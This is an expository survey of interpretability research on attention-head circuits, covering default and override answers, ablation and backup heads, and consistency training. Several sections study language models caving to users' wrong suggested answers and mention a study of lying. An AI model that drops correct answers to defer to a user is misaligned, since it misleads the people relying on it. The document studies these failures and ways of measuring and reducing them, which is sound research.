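To check that their transfer test can fail, Makou and colleagues built a case in which it should. They trained ten small transformers, each with four layers of four heads, on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the context and answer from a table memorised in training. The researchers call the first token a cue, although it selects a rule and does not hint at an answer.

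Seven of the models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules used different components. In six models, removing the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised table, and removing the MLP blocks from the same layers did the reverse. The researchers ran the full procedure on these six.

Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, which is not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. The circuits also failed to transfer between rules. A circuit for one rule scored 58% on the other, where choosing at random between the two rules' answers would score 50%. Transfer efficiency was about −0.06, so the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

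The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this different. One rule depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks, and the researchers kept only the models with a clean separation. Two routes through overlapping sets of heads, like those Franco and colleagues describe in GPT-2 small, would be much harder to tell apart. The control shows that success with rare and common words wasn't inevitable, but it doesn't show how small a difference the test can detect.

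### Several circuits that pass the same tests

More generally, a search can return different circuits for one computation because more than one circuit can be a valid explanation. Makou and colleagues describe work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who trained very small networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. Because the networks were so small, Méloux and colleagues could check every possible explanation. They found many circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal states. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size.

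This is a problem of non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence is not enough to determine which of several explanations is correct. For example, the function "exactly one of A and B is true" has at least two natural algorithms. One checks that A or B is true and that they are not both true. The other checks for A without B, then for B without A, and accepts either. Both give the right output for every input. If a network has units that fit both descriptions, a researcher who tests only whether a circuit gives the right output could accept either one.

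A search for circuits in a language model could find different circuits for the same behaviour for three reasons. The search may be noisy. The model may have one mechanism that allows many small substitutions, so several minimal circuits are equally good. Or the model may have several complete routes that work independently. Makou and colleagues conclude that their results directly support the first two explanations and are compatible with the third.

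When they removed a circuit and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the others. This counts against the strongest form of the third explanation, because a model with a second complete route that shared no connections with the first should still have been able to do the task. The alternatives therefore probably overlap in some essential steps.

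Because of non-identifiability, neither finding different lists of heads nor finding one list that works can prove whether a model has separate mechanisms or a single default circuit.

### When the template changes

The reply from Makou and colleagues doesn't settle the case of Franco and colleagues, because changing the order of the names can change which rules solve the task. Copying works the same way for rare and common words, but a model could solve BABA prompts by choosing the second name in the pair, a rule that would give the wrong answer on every ABBA prompt. Two circuits could therefore fail to transfer because they implement different rules. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that a change of template can alter the structure of the task, and they point out that Franco and colleagues did not run a transfer test.

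The two studies also compare circuits at different levels of detail. Makou and colleagues treat two circuits as matching if they contain the same connections, even if the signals passing along them differ. Franco and colleagues found the clearest differences in those signals. The frequency study explicitly excludes specialisation inside a component.

Noise alone can't explain the families in GPT-2 small, because random variation would not sort circuits by name order. But a systematic difference isn't enough to show separate mechanisms, because word frequency also systematically affected which connections the search selected, and the circuits still transferred.

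The missing experiment would run the ABBA circuit on BABA prompts, and the BABA circuit on ABBA prompts, with the rest of the model disabled. Researchers could also take the signals that steer head 9.9 on ABBA prompts and insert them on BABA prompts. If the head then attended to the first name, the two prompt families would share the final step but differ in the input they give it. Nainani and colleagues provide the closest existing evidence. In their hand-made IOI variants, the circuit kept all the original heads but needed additional connections.

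The differences among the four cues in Gupta and colleagues' experiments are more like differences in template than differences in word frequency, since a user's opinion and a wrongly labelled example differ in form and position. The researchers tested transfer at the level of heads by leaving one cue out of the selection, and the test succeeded in both models where they tried it. It could have succeeded even if each cue sent a different signal through those heads.

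## Experiments in which a default answer is overridden

Leaving one cue out of the selection can show that several cues share a set of heads, but not that the model uses those heads by default. To test whether it does, researchers need prompts where the model gives its default answer and prompts where something leads it to give a different answer, called the override answer.

Removing a set of heads should then have different effects depending on what the heads do:

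| Role of the removed heads | Prompts where the model gave the override answer | Prompts where the model gave the default answer |
|---|---|---|
| They carry the override | The model returns to the default answer | The answer stays the same |
| They carry the default | The answer stays the same | The answer breaks down |
| They select every answer | The answer breaks down | The answer breaks down |

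If a few heads carry the default, as the default-circuit claim holds, the result should match the second row. Two equal routes would give neither pattern. In the small transformers with two known rules, for example, each rule depended on its own components, and neither rule took over when the other failed.

### The colour of a blue strawberry

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* ran this test on five models that take images as well as text. The models saw pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and were asked two questions about each. "What color is this strawberry here?" calls for the colour in the picture (the image answer), while "What color is a strawberry usually?" calls for stored knowledge (the memory answer).

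The models answered the second question correctly 92% to 96% of the time with ordinary pictures. Accuracy fell to between 18% and 56% with recoloured pictures, mostly because the models reported the colour they were shown. The researchers therefore treat the colour in the picture as the default answer. For the head experiments, they kept only pictures on which a model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 of the 467 pictures, depending on the model.

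To find the relevant heads, they swapped one head's output at a time, at the last token, between the two questions about the same picture. They combined the effects of swapping in each direction into one score. Heads whose scores were more than two standard deviations from the mean counted as "promoting" if the swapped-in output pulled the answer towards that of the run it came from, and as "suppressing" if it pushed the answer away. Together, the two groups make up 2.5% to 4.8% of each model's heads.

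That percentage is weak evidence that the circuit is small, because if the scores followed a normal distribution, about 4.6% of heads would lie beyond two standard deviations regardless of their function. The ablations are much more informative. The researchers set the outputs of all promoting heads to zero at the last token and counted how often the model switched to the competing answer.

| Model | Promoting heads removed | Memory answers that switched | Image answers that switched |
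|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without the promoting heads (the first row of the earlier table), the models can still report the colour in the picture, but they usually say that strawberries are blue even when asked about their usual colour. These few heads therefore carry the override, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. The cue experiments are similar, since resetting eight heads to their uncued outputs usually restores the answer that Gupta and colleagues recorded without the cue.

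Models also differ widely in how much the override depends on a single head. In PaliGemma 3B, removing head 15.7 alone switched 58.7% of memory answers. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing any single head switched at most 9.4%, and 85.5% of the answers that switched when the whole group was removed did not switch when any one head was removed.

The choice of heads was stable. The researchers divided each model's examples into five parts and repeated the selection with each part left out in turn. They found exactly the same promoting heads in 19 of 25 runs, and the Jaccard overlap never fell below 0.88. This makes it unlikely that a few unusual pictures determined the result, although the ablations used the same examples as the selection.

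Repeating the whole procedure on 42 pictures of other oddities, such as a snowplow clearing sand, identified 83% to 100% of the original promoting heads again. Removing the heads selected on these pictures switched 38% to 59% of memory answers and 4% to 14% of image answers. The difference was statistically significant in every model except LLaVA-NeXT, but each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures.

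### Other explanations for the asymmetry

Memory answers might simply be easier to disturb. Ablating random heads would test this directly, but the study reports no such test. Removing the suppressing heads is a rough substitute, although there are fewer of them. It switched between 0.5% and 19.2% of memory answers but less than 1% of image answers. So memory answers probably are easier to disturb, but this explains only part of the effect of removing the promoting heads.

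The heads might also respond to the word "usually" instead of resolving a conflict between the picture and the model's memory. The researchers found them by changing the question while keeping the picture fixed, so a head that makes the model follow the question's wording would score highly. The second set of pictures doesn't rule this out, because the researchers used the same kind of question pair with it. They acknowledge the problem and propose varying the question and the picture independently. Removing the heads when the model is given no picture would also help. If the model still answered that strawberries are red, the heads would be needed to override the picture but not to recall the colour.

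The selection method also favours heads that matter for memory answers. A head that reads the colour from the picture may do the same thing under both questions, so swapping its output between them would have no effect. The researchers therefore made a second selection, keeping the question fixed and swapping outputs between the ordinary and the recoloured picture.

Removing the promoting heads from this selection switched 40.6% of image answers in Qwen-VL 3B, 32.1% in LLaVA-NeXT and 9.0% in Qwen-VL 7B. It switched less than 4% of memory answers in these three models, so the asymmetry was reversed. In the two PaliGemma models, it still switched more memory answers than image answers. As the researchers emphasise, image answers never switched as often as memory answers did in the main experiment, which supports the view that image answers are more robust. But in three of the five models, image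 answers also depend partly on heads of their own, which makes "default" a matter of degree.

The claim that single heads are sufficient to restore memory answers is also poorly supported. When the researchers moved a single head's output from the "here" question to the "usually" question, the answer changed in 26.9% to 74.0% of cases, which shows that the override needs the head's normal output. The opposite patch, which tests whether a head can produce a memory answer where the model would have given an image answer, changed at most 2.6% of answers. The promoting heads may be sufficient as a group, but the study reports this kind of patch only for single components and for the whole residual stream.

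### The order in which the answers appear

The researchers also patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. Patching in states from the "here" question changed half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than patching in states from the "usually" question. They take this as further evidence that the image answer comes first and the memory answer needs more computation.

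Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, appear to have found the opposite order. They showed ten models recoloured pictures from the same dataset and used the logit lens to see which colour each layer favoured at the last token. On average, the colour in the picture overtook the usual colour only after 36% to 71% of the layers.

The results are easier to reconcile in LLaVA-NeXT, which both groups tested. There the picture's colour overtook the usual one around layer 13 of 32, and patches from the "here" question could change half of the answers from layer 12. Colour information from the picture probably reaches the last token around these layers. The logit lens may favour the usual colour before then because the object's name suggests it, or because the lens is unreliable in early layers. After that, the picture's colour leads unless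 later heads override it.

The patching experiments by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues expose a more serious gap. The researchers replaced states from a recoloured picture with states from the ordinary one. Doing this at every token switched between 60% and 84% of answers to the usual colour, but doing it only at the last token switched at most 1%. The image tokens carried almost all of the effect, so the colour information was evidently still there at the patched layers.

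*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* ablated heads only at the last token, so it could not test whether a few heads working over the image tokens are essential to the image answer. The default may therefore depend on a small circuit too, but at an earlier stage than the experiment covered.

### Stored knowledge as the default

The choice of baseline determines which answer counts as the default. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treats stored knowledge as the default, because it determines the answer when the model has no picture, and treats the picture as the override. Given only the words "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT continues with "moon". When it is also given a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "sun" becomes more likely.

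Researchers tested LLaVA-NeXT 7B and Gemma 3 12B, using the logit lens to pick 20 heads that favour the stored answer and 20 that favour the picture. They then strengthened the first group's attention to the text and weakened the second group's attention to the image. This raised LLaVA-NeXT's preference for the stored answer from 27% to 74% of examples, and the opposite change lowered it to 16%. The same changes to 100 random heads had little effect.

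In a separate test, Ortu and colleagues reduced how much the picture-favouring heads attended to the image while the model answered ordinary questions about images. Accuracy did not change, so the model does not need these heads for ordinary vision. They seem to matter mainly when the picture contradicts stored knowledge, as expected if their role is to override a default answer.

Two studies of LLaVA-NeXT identify different answers as the default, and each finds a small set of heads that supports the override. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because one study defines the default as the answer given without a picture and the other as the answer that survives ablation. The main intervention by Ortu and colleagues shows that changing the heads can control the answer, but it changed both groups of heads at once, so it can't show whether either answer would survive without its own heads.

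An override may also be spread over many components. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) studies Llama-3-8B on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does. The logit lens showed that layers 0 to 23 favoured "Defect". The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 0.95 at layer 30, and the last layer lowered it to 0.39.

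Removing the five heads that attend most to the opponent's past moves shifted the final probability by only 0.041, while removing all 32 heads in layer 10 shifted it by 0.220. By contrast, changing the residual stream along a single direction could move the model from certain defection to near-certain cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the override is distributed. However, they chose the five heads by what those heads attend to rather than by their effect on the answer, so a different small set might still produce much of the override.

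### Declining to answer by default

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a default answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says that it can't find a record of him. This reply is promoted by a group of "can't answer" features, which are directions in the model's internal state that tend to represent particular concepts. These features are on by default because they receive input from other features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant.

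The name Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features and allow the model to reply "Basketball". The default of declining to answer depends on the chat format. Without the markers for user and assistant, the same model guesses that Batkin, a name it doesn't know, plays pickleball.

The researchers tested the mechanism by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited those features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies that expressed uncertainty, such as "Underspecified". The inhibition experiment matters most for the asymmetry test because removing the override should restore the default, and it did so only partly.

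In a clearer case, the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher. The model named a well-known paper that he did not write, and its "known answer" features were weakly active. Strongly inhibiting these features eventually made the model decline to answer. The interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and the researchers say they have probably captured only part of the mechanism.

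Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for August 2025 describes a different override in the same model. Post-training makes a helpful assistant the default persona, but an instruction at the start of the prompt can replace it. The model normally answers 3√3 when asked for the square root of 27. When told "You are a preschool student", it replies that it doesn't know and suggests playing with blocks. Features for preschool children and for role-playing as a child promote this reply. Amplifying one of these features, without the instruction, made the model say it was five years old.

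Declining to answer is the default for unfamiliar names, but with the preschool persona it replaces the default answer. A component that promotes "I don't know" could therefore appear in both mechanisms. The persona result comes from a single example that Anthropic presents as preliminary. It shows that the feature can produce the persona, but not that removing the feature would restore the normal answer.

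### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Neither Anthropic result identifies the heads involved, because both rely on attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* builds these graphs with a replacement model, in which more interpretable features stand in for the MLP blocks. Each node is a feature, and each edge gives one feature's influence on another. The method freezes the attention weights to keep this influence linear, much as RelP does.

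Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain that this loses two kinds of information. The graph does not show why a head attended where it did, and it adds up the contributions of all heads. For two features in adjacent layers, the part of an edge that passes through attention is

Σ_h a_s a_t (v_t · O_h V_h v_s) A_h

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the sending and receiving features, v_s and v_t are their directions, V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices, and A_h is the attention weight between the two positions. Suppose an edge from a "Michael Jordan" feature to a "known answer" feature has a strength of 0.9. One head could supply all of it, or nine heads could supply 0.1 each. Another prompt could show the same edge with different heads behind it.

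A graph with frozen attention does not explain why attention shifts, which is a serious omission for studying overrides. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the classified heads shift attention from the image to the text when the question is about the usual colour, and this shift may be the main step in the override.

Kamath and colleagues calculate each head's contribution separately and break down its attention scores into interactions between features. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red, the features on "banana" did little to explain the difference in its answers. The answers differed because different heads carried the information. One set attended to "banana" when the colour was right, and another did so when it was wrong. Changing the features that these heads compare turned "Yes" into "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish correct from incorrect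 sums, but the researchers report no interventions for sums.

Kamath and colleagues found something closer to a default in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The heads that carried the letter of the answer had a constant tendency to attend to options marked internally as correct, and the multiple-choice format strengthened this tendency. Moving the "correct answer" feature to another option changed the model's choice. This fits the idea that some late heads select whichever option earlier processing has marked, but the evidence comes from one prompt in one model. Kamath and colleagues did not apply the method to unfamiliar names, so we still don't know which heads let a familiar name override the refusal.

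## Removing or weakening the shared heads

In the experiments with recoloured pictures, removing a few heads restored the default answer. By contrast, removing any single head hardly lowers the caving rate in most models, although resetting eight cue heads in Llama-3.1-8B reverses 92% of flips.

### One head at a time

Gupta and colleagues used mean ablation to test 40 to 50 heads in each of five models. In four models, removing the best of these heads lowered the caving rate by at most one percentage point more than removing a random head. In the fifth, OLMo-2-7B, removing head 18.19 lowered the caving rate from 58% to 48% of the questions the model still answered correctly without a cue, but accuracy on uncued questions fell from 100% to 83%.

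Part of that ten-point drop may come from a change in which questions count. Suppose the model answers 100 questions correctly without a cue and caves on 58 of them. The ablation has no effect on caving, but it makes the model miss 17 of those 58 even without a cue. Those 17 no longer count, so the caving rate falls to 41 out of 83, or 49%. This is an extreme case, but models tend to cave on questions they were less sure about, and an ablation is most likely to make them miss those same questions.

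The other four results don't contradict the success of patching eight heads, because an answer flips only when the other option takes the lead. Suppose a cue puts the wrong option ahead by 1.5 logits, with each of eight heads adding 0.5 to that lead and the rest of the model reducing it by 2.5. Removing one head leaves the wrong option ahead by 1.0, so the answer stays the same. Removing all eight puts the correct option ahead by 2.5, so the answer flips.

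Patching is also a stronger intervention than ablation. It inserts the head's output from the uncued run, which may favour the correct option, whereas mean ablation inserts an average, which may favour neither. If a head adds 0.5 to the wrong option with the cue and 0.5 to the correct option without it, patching changes the logit difference by 1.0 and mean ablation by only 0.5. This may be why patching head 18.19 alone reversed 53% of flips in the final OLMo-2-7B model, far more than we would expect from ablating it.

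Gupta and colleagues conclude that no single head is necessary, which is reasonable for the heads they searched. But their main tests don't ablate all eight heads together, so we don't know whether the model could still follow cues without any of them. In the lying study, Pandey removed a whole set of heads, and in the 70B models that set was sufficient but not uniquely necessary.

### Redundancy, compensation and damage

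When an ablation has a small or ambiguous effect, there are at least three possible reasons, and researchers can test each of them.

| Explanation | What happens when a head is removed | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy inside the set | The other heads keep pushing as before, and their push is enough | Remove the heads together and check whether their effects on the logit difference add up |
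| Compensation by later layers | Later components change their output and make up for the loss | Remove the head while holding later components at their original outputs, and check whether the effect grows |
| Damage from the ablation | The model gets worse at the question itself | Measure accuracy without the cue, and remove other heads that do equal damage |

Redundancy and compensation can produce the same number of flips, so telling them apart requires a graded measure. In the example with eight heads, each removal lowers the lead by 0.5, and the effects add up. If later components compensate, removing the heads and their backups together should lower the lead by more than the sum of their separate effects.

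The drop in OLMo-2-7B's uncued accuracy suggests damage, although removing part of a common readout would also cause it. For the other four models, the reported ablations can't distinguish redundancy from compensation.

### Backup heads and counterweights

Researchers have known about compensation since at least the study of indirect object identification (IOI), where the Backup Name Movers took over from disabled heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described it more generally. When they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another compensated. They also found that late MLP blocks lower the score of the most likely token.

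Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. This was surprising because dropout would be an obvious explanation for why models develop backups.

Compensation of this kind, now usually called self-repair, makes backups hard to find. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head on any measure of single heads in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads. If the effect of ablating the candidate grows from, say, 0.02 to 0.30, it is probably a backup, whereas a head with an effect of 0.30 both times matters but isn't compensating for anything.

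The method was tested on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Removing the three Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight known backups had 1.9 times the effect of the separate removals combined, as expected if the backups compensate for the missing Name Movers. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

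Gong and colleagues also controlled for damage by drawing 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, harm to the task and change in the model's output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, and the ranking was slightly worse than chance. When they removed the real Name Movers but froze the selected backups at their original outputs, performance fell sharply. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, and their response helps keep the behaviour intact.

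It is less certain whether such heads form a spare route. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent compensation comes from components, which they call counterweights, that were already opposing the removed signal. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which helps offset the loss.

They studied how four models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons along a scale λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is halfway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 is its value for the opposite version. They then measured how much a later unit r contributes to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

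E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the unit's contribution at λ = 0, and γ_r is the slope. A counterweight has a negative slope, so it contributes more as the signal weakens. If a backup switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution would instead stay flat and then rise.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the response at values in between reasonably well. On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs were all linked to words for truth or falsity, and the number of counterweights depends partly on that choice. They also note that other smooth curves could fit the data.

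A dormant backup and a counterweight can look the same in the test that Gong and colleagues used. If own_r is 1 and γ_r is −1, the unit contributes 0 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is removed and 2 when it is reversed. This unit looks like a dormant backup if it is measured only with and without the signal, but its contribution changes linearly with the signal. Distinguishing the two requires interventions of several strengths.

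Ablation sets that strength imprecisely. Ahmad and colleagues show that setting a neuron to zero, or to its average over a dataset, gives it a different λ on each prompt. An ablation may therefore remove most of the signal on one prompt and overshoot on another, and averaging the results across prompts hides this.

Both kinds of response can occur in one model. In Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten retrieval heads one at a time. The backup heads' response grows, while the copy-suppression heads, which make the token the model is about to predict less likely, lose nearly all their effect. Removing the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the inputs of selected backups does not reproduce the backups' response, so the backups must also depend on changes that reach them by other paths.

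None of these experiments involves misleading cues, but the cue circuit could behave similarly. A later head that pushes against whichever option is ahead would oppose the cued option, and removing a cue head would weaken that opposition. The caving rate would then barely change, even though no second route carries the cue.

Later layers were free to compensate when Gupta and colleagues reset eight heads in Llama, but nearly all the flips still returned to the correct answer, which limits how much compensation can explain. In Qwen-2.5-14B, compensation could be part of the reason most flips remained. Holding the later layers fixed during the patch would test this.

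### Turning down attention to the cue

Instead of removing heads, Gupta and colleagues also weakened the cue itself by scaling the attention that later tokens pay to it. The researchers added log λ to each head's attention scores for the cue tokens before the softmax, where λ is now a scaling factor. This multiplies the cue's share by λ before the weights are adjusted to add up to one again. If A is the cue's original share of a head's attention, the new share is

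λA / (λA + 1 − A)

A head that gives 60% of its attention to the cue therefore gives it about 13% when λ is 0.1. When λ is 0, later tokens cannot attend to the cue. The figures below are for Gemma-2-2b and the cue "I think the answer is X".

| | Normal attention | λ = 0.1 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cue: share of answers that match it | 84% | 31% | 14% (no cue) |
| Correct cue: share of correct answers | 98% | 67% | 57% (λ = 0) |

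Scaling the shared heads by a factor of 0.1 removed 75% of the caving that the wrong cue had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that the correct cue had added. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, with 40 questions for each kind of cue, it removed 85% of the added caving and 60% of the added accuracy. Scaling weakens the effect of both good and bad advice, and Gemma itself doesn't reliably distinguish between them. When the user began with "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong", Gemma still chose the option the user named on 71% of questions.

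This intervention acts in every layer and every head, so it does not isolate the shared heads. Information can leave the cue tokens only through attention, so at λ = 0 the cue can have almost no influence. We would see the same result whether all cues shared one circuit or each had its own.

Scaling attention in only part of the model is more informative. When Gupta and colleagues raised the scaling factor from 0 to 4 in layers 10 to 15 of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, susceptibility (the rise in the probability of the cued option) went from 0.05 to 0.23. Scaling attention only at the reader heads barely changed susceptibility (from 0.19 to 0.17), although these heads often attend to the cued letter. In OLMo-2-7B, scaling attention at the reader heads raised susceptibility from 0.23 to 0.37, but scaling it in six middle layers had a larger effect.

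The Llama result suggests that much of the cue's influence enters through middle-layer attention outside the readers. But the result doesn't fully separate that influence from the shared heads, because two of Llama's three listed writers are in layer 15.

A test with two-turn conversations points to the same layers. Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to a user's challenge and to the scripted reply that followed it. In Llama, blocking it only in layers 10 to 15 reduced retractions of correct answers from 37% to 0%, while blocking it in random groups of six layers had no effect. In Gemma-2-2b, blocking it in layers 13 to 18 reduced retractions from 36% to 1%. But this leaves the model with little more than the question and its own correct answer, so almost nothing remains to prompt a retraction.

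### Training models to ignore cues

Training can also weaken the influence of cues, and patching can show whether the remaining errors still depend on the same heads. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They took most of the heads from their earlier study, *Many Biases, One Circuit*, so the new results extend that work but don't independently confirm it.

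Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. The study compares four methods:

- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) uses the model's own uncued answers as training targets for the cued prompts.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) makes the residual stream on a cued prompt resemble the one on the uncued prompt.
- Attention consistency training (AttCT) does the same for attention patterns.
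- Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the cued letter about equally often with and without the cue.

Each method used the same 1,213 questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. This cue was correct for 239 questions and wrong for the rest. After training, the researchers collected the remaining flips on new questions, including flips caused by five kinds of cue not used in training. They then reset seven heads in Gemma and three in Llama (15.8, 17.24 and 18.28) to the outputs they produce without a cue.

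| Training | Gemma: caving on the trained cue | Gemma: remaining flips reversed | Llama: caving on the trained cue | Llama: remaining flips reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 82% | 56% | 65% |
| BCT | 12% | 84% | 35% | 60% |
| ACT | 24% | 84% | 24% | 68% |
| AttCT | 26% | 86% | 27% | 69% |
| RMCT | 9% | 91% | 4% | 81% |

All four methods reduced caving on the trained cue, but resetting the heads still reversed most of the remaining flips. Resetting random heads from the same layers reversed at most 12%. In Llama, resetting head 17.24 alone reversed between 46% and 63% after training. Most of the remaining flips came from cues that the training had not used, but resetting the heads also reversed 72% to 97% of flips on the trained cue. Some of those percentages are based on very few flips, such as five for RMCT in Llama.

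The training evidently did not push the remaining errors onto a different route. A common readout would give the same result however the model had been trained. The remaining flips are the ones that training failed to prevent, so patching them can't show how it prevented the others.

To study the flips that training did prevent, Gupta and colleagues copied attention weights from a trained model into the original one, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the shared heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement. Copying the block that contains the shared heads reproduced 11% to 38%, and copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. These percentages don't add up to 100 because changes in different blocks can prevent the same flip. The test could not locate the improvement from RMCT, which also changes weights outside attention.

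Training with ACT or AttCT therefore seems to mainly change what reaches the shared heads. Gemma's early readers give some support for this. They attended about a fifth less to the cue on questions where training had prevented a flip, and at most 2% less where the model still flipped. But across all the trained-cue questions tested, their attention to the cue fell by only 11% to 14%, well short of the 30% the researchers had predicted.

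Correct cues also lost influence, as they did with attention scaling. On questions that Llama answered wrongly without a cue, it originally followed a correct cue 66% of the time and a wrong one 57% of the time. After ACT, these rates fell to 18% and 15%. This is a natural result of the training objective, which a model can satisfy by ignoring every cue. Using targets that took the cue's correctness into account mostly made BCT less effective.

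The improvement also depended on where the cue appeared. ACT removed over 90% of caving in both models when the cue came before the question, as in training, but less than 10% when it came at the end of the prompt. RMCT in Llama was less sensitive to position, removing 97% in the first position and 62% in the second. If training had made the shared heads unresponsive to cues, moving the cue should have mattered much less. The strong effect of position fits a change in how earlier layers process the cue, with the heads still able to respond when the cue appears elsewhere in the prompt.

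## Stability of the heads through training and across models

Consistency training is a short intervention on a finished model, and most of the flips that remained after it still depended on the same heads. Pretraining and the post-training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant change a model far more. Knowing about a default circuit would be more useful if its heads kept their roles through both stages, and more useful still if separately trained models had similar heads.

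Evidence on one of these points is only weak evidence on the others. For example, a head may keep its role throughout post-training even though it took over that role from another head late in pretraining, and it may have no counterpart in any other model.

### Leading heads that change during pretraining

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied pretraining in the Pythia models, which have 154 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) over 300 billion tokens. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which promotes the next item in a series such as the days of the week, lost that role near the end of training, as another head became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

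The researchers then checked whether the procedure for the IOI task had changed along with the heads. They measured three links in the circuit: from the heads that detect repetition to the S-Inhibition Heads, from those to the Name Movers, and from the last heads to the answer. For each link they calculated

effect of removing the heads of this type / effect of removing all components that could act at this point

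Once the circuit had formed, these ratios stayed fairly steady in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, generally above 50% and above 70% for the last link. This is evidence that the algorithm persisted while individual heads came and went. The ratios don't show that the heads themselves were stable, because the researchers identified the heads again at each checkpoint, and the ratios could have stayed the same even if every head had changed.

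Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed individual heads more closely. Their task is verb agreement in English: the model should continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Let G be the log-probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. They scored each head on two measures:

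necessity = (G − G_averaged) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

G_averaged is the value of G after replacing the head's output with its average, and G_swapped is the value after replacing it with the head's output on the other sentence of the pair. G_other is the model's preference between the same two verb forms on that other sentence, so it is normally negative. In the final version of Pythia-1B, G is 3.48 and G_other is −3.48. Averaging the output of head 13.7 lowers G to 1.15, so necessity is 67%. Swapping its output lowers G to −1.25, so sufficiency is 68%.

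The table gives the lower of the two scores for the three main heads in Pythia-1B.

| Training step | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43% | 48% | under 2% |
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 (end) | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The model handled 99% of the sentence pairs correctly by step 2,000 and 95% at the end of training, but the heads kept changing long after this behaviour had settled. Head 15.7 was the main agreement head at step 2,000 but had almost no effect by the end. The change was gradual, and for thousands of steps the model used all three heads at once.

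The MLP neurons that process the subject were steadier. At step 18,000, about 21 neurons were enough to account for half of the effect, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the end of training. Path patching showed that the important neurons acted mostly through head 15.7 early in training and through 13.7 later, so a different head came to carry much of the same information to the verb.

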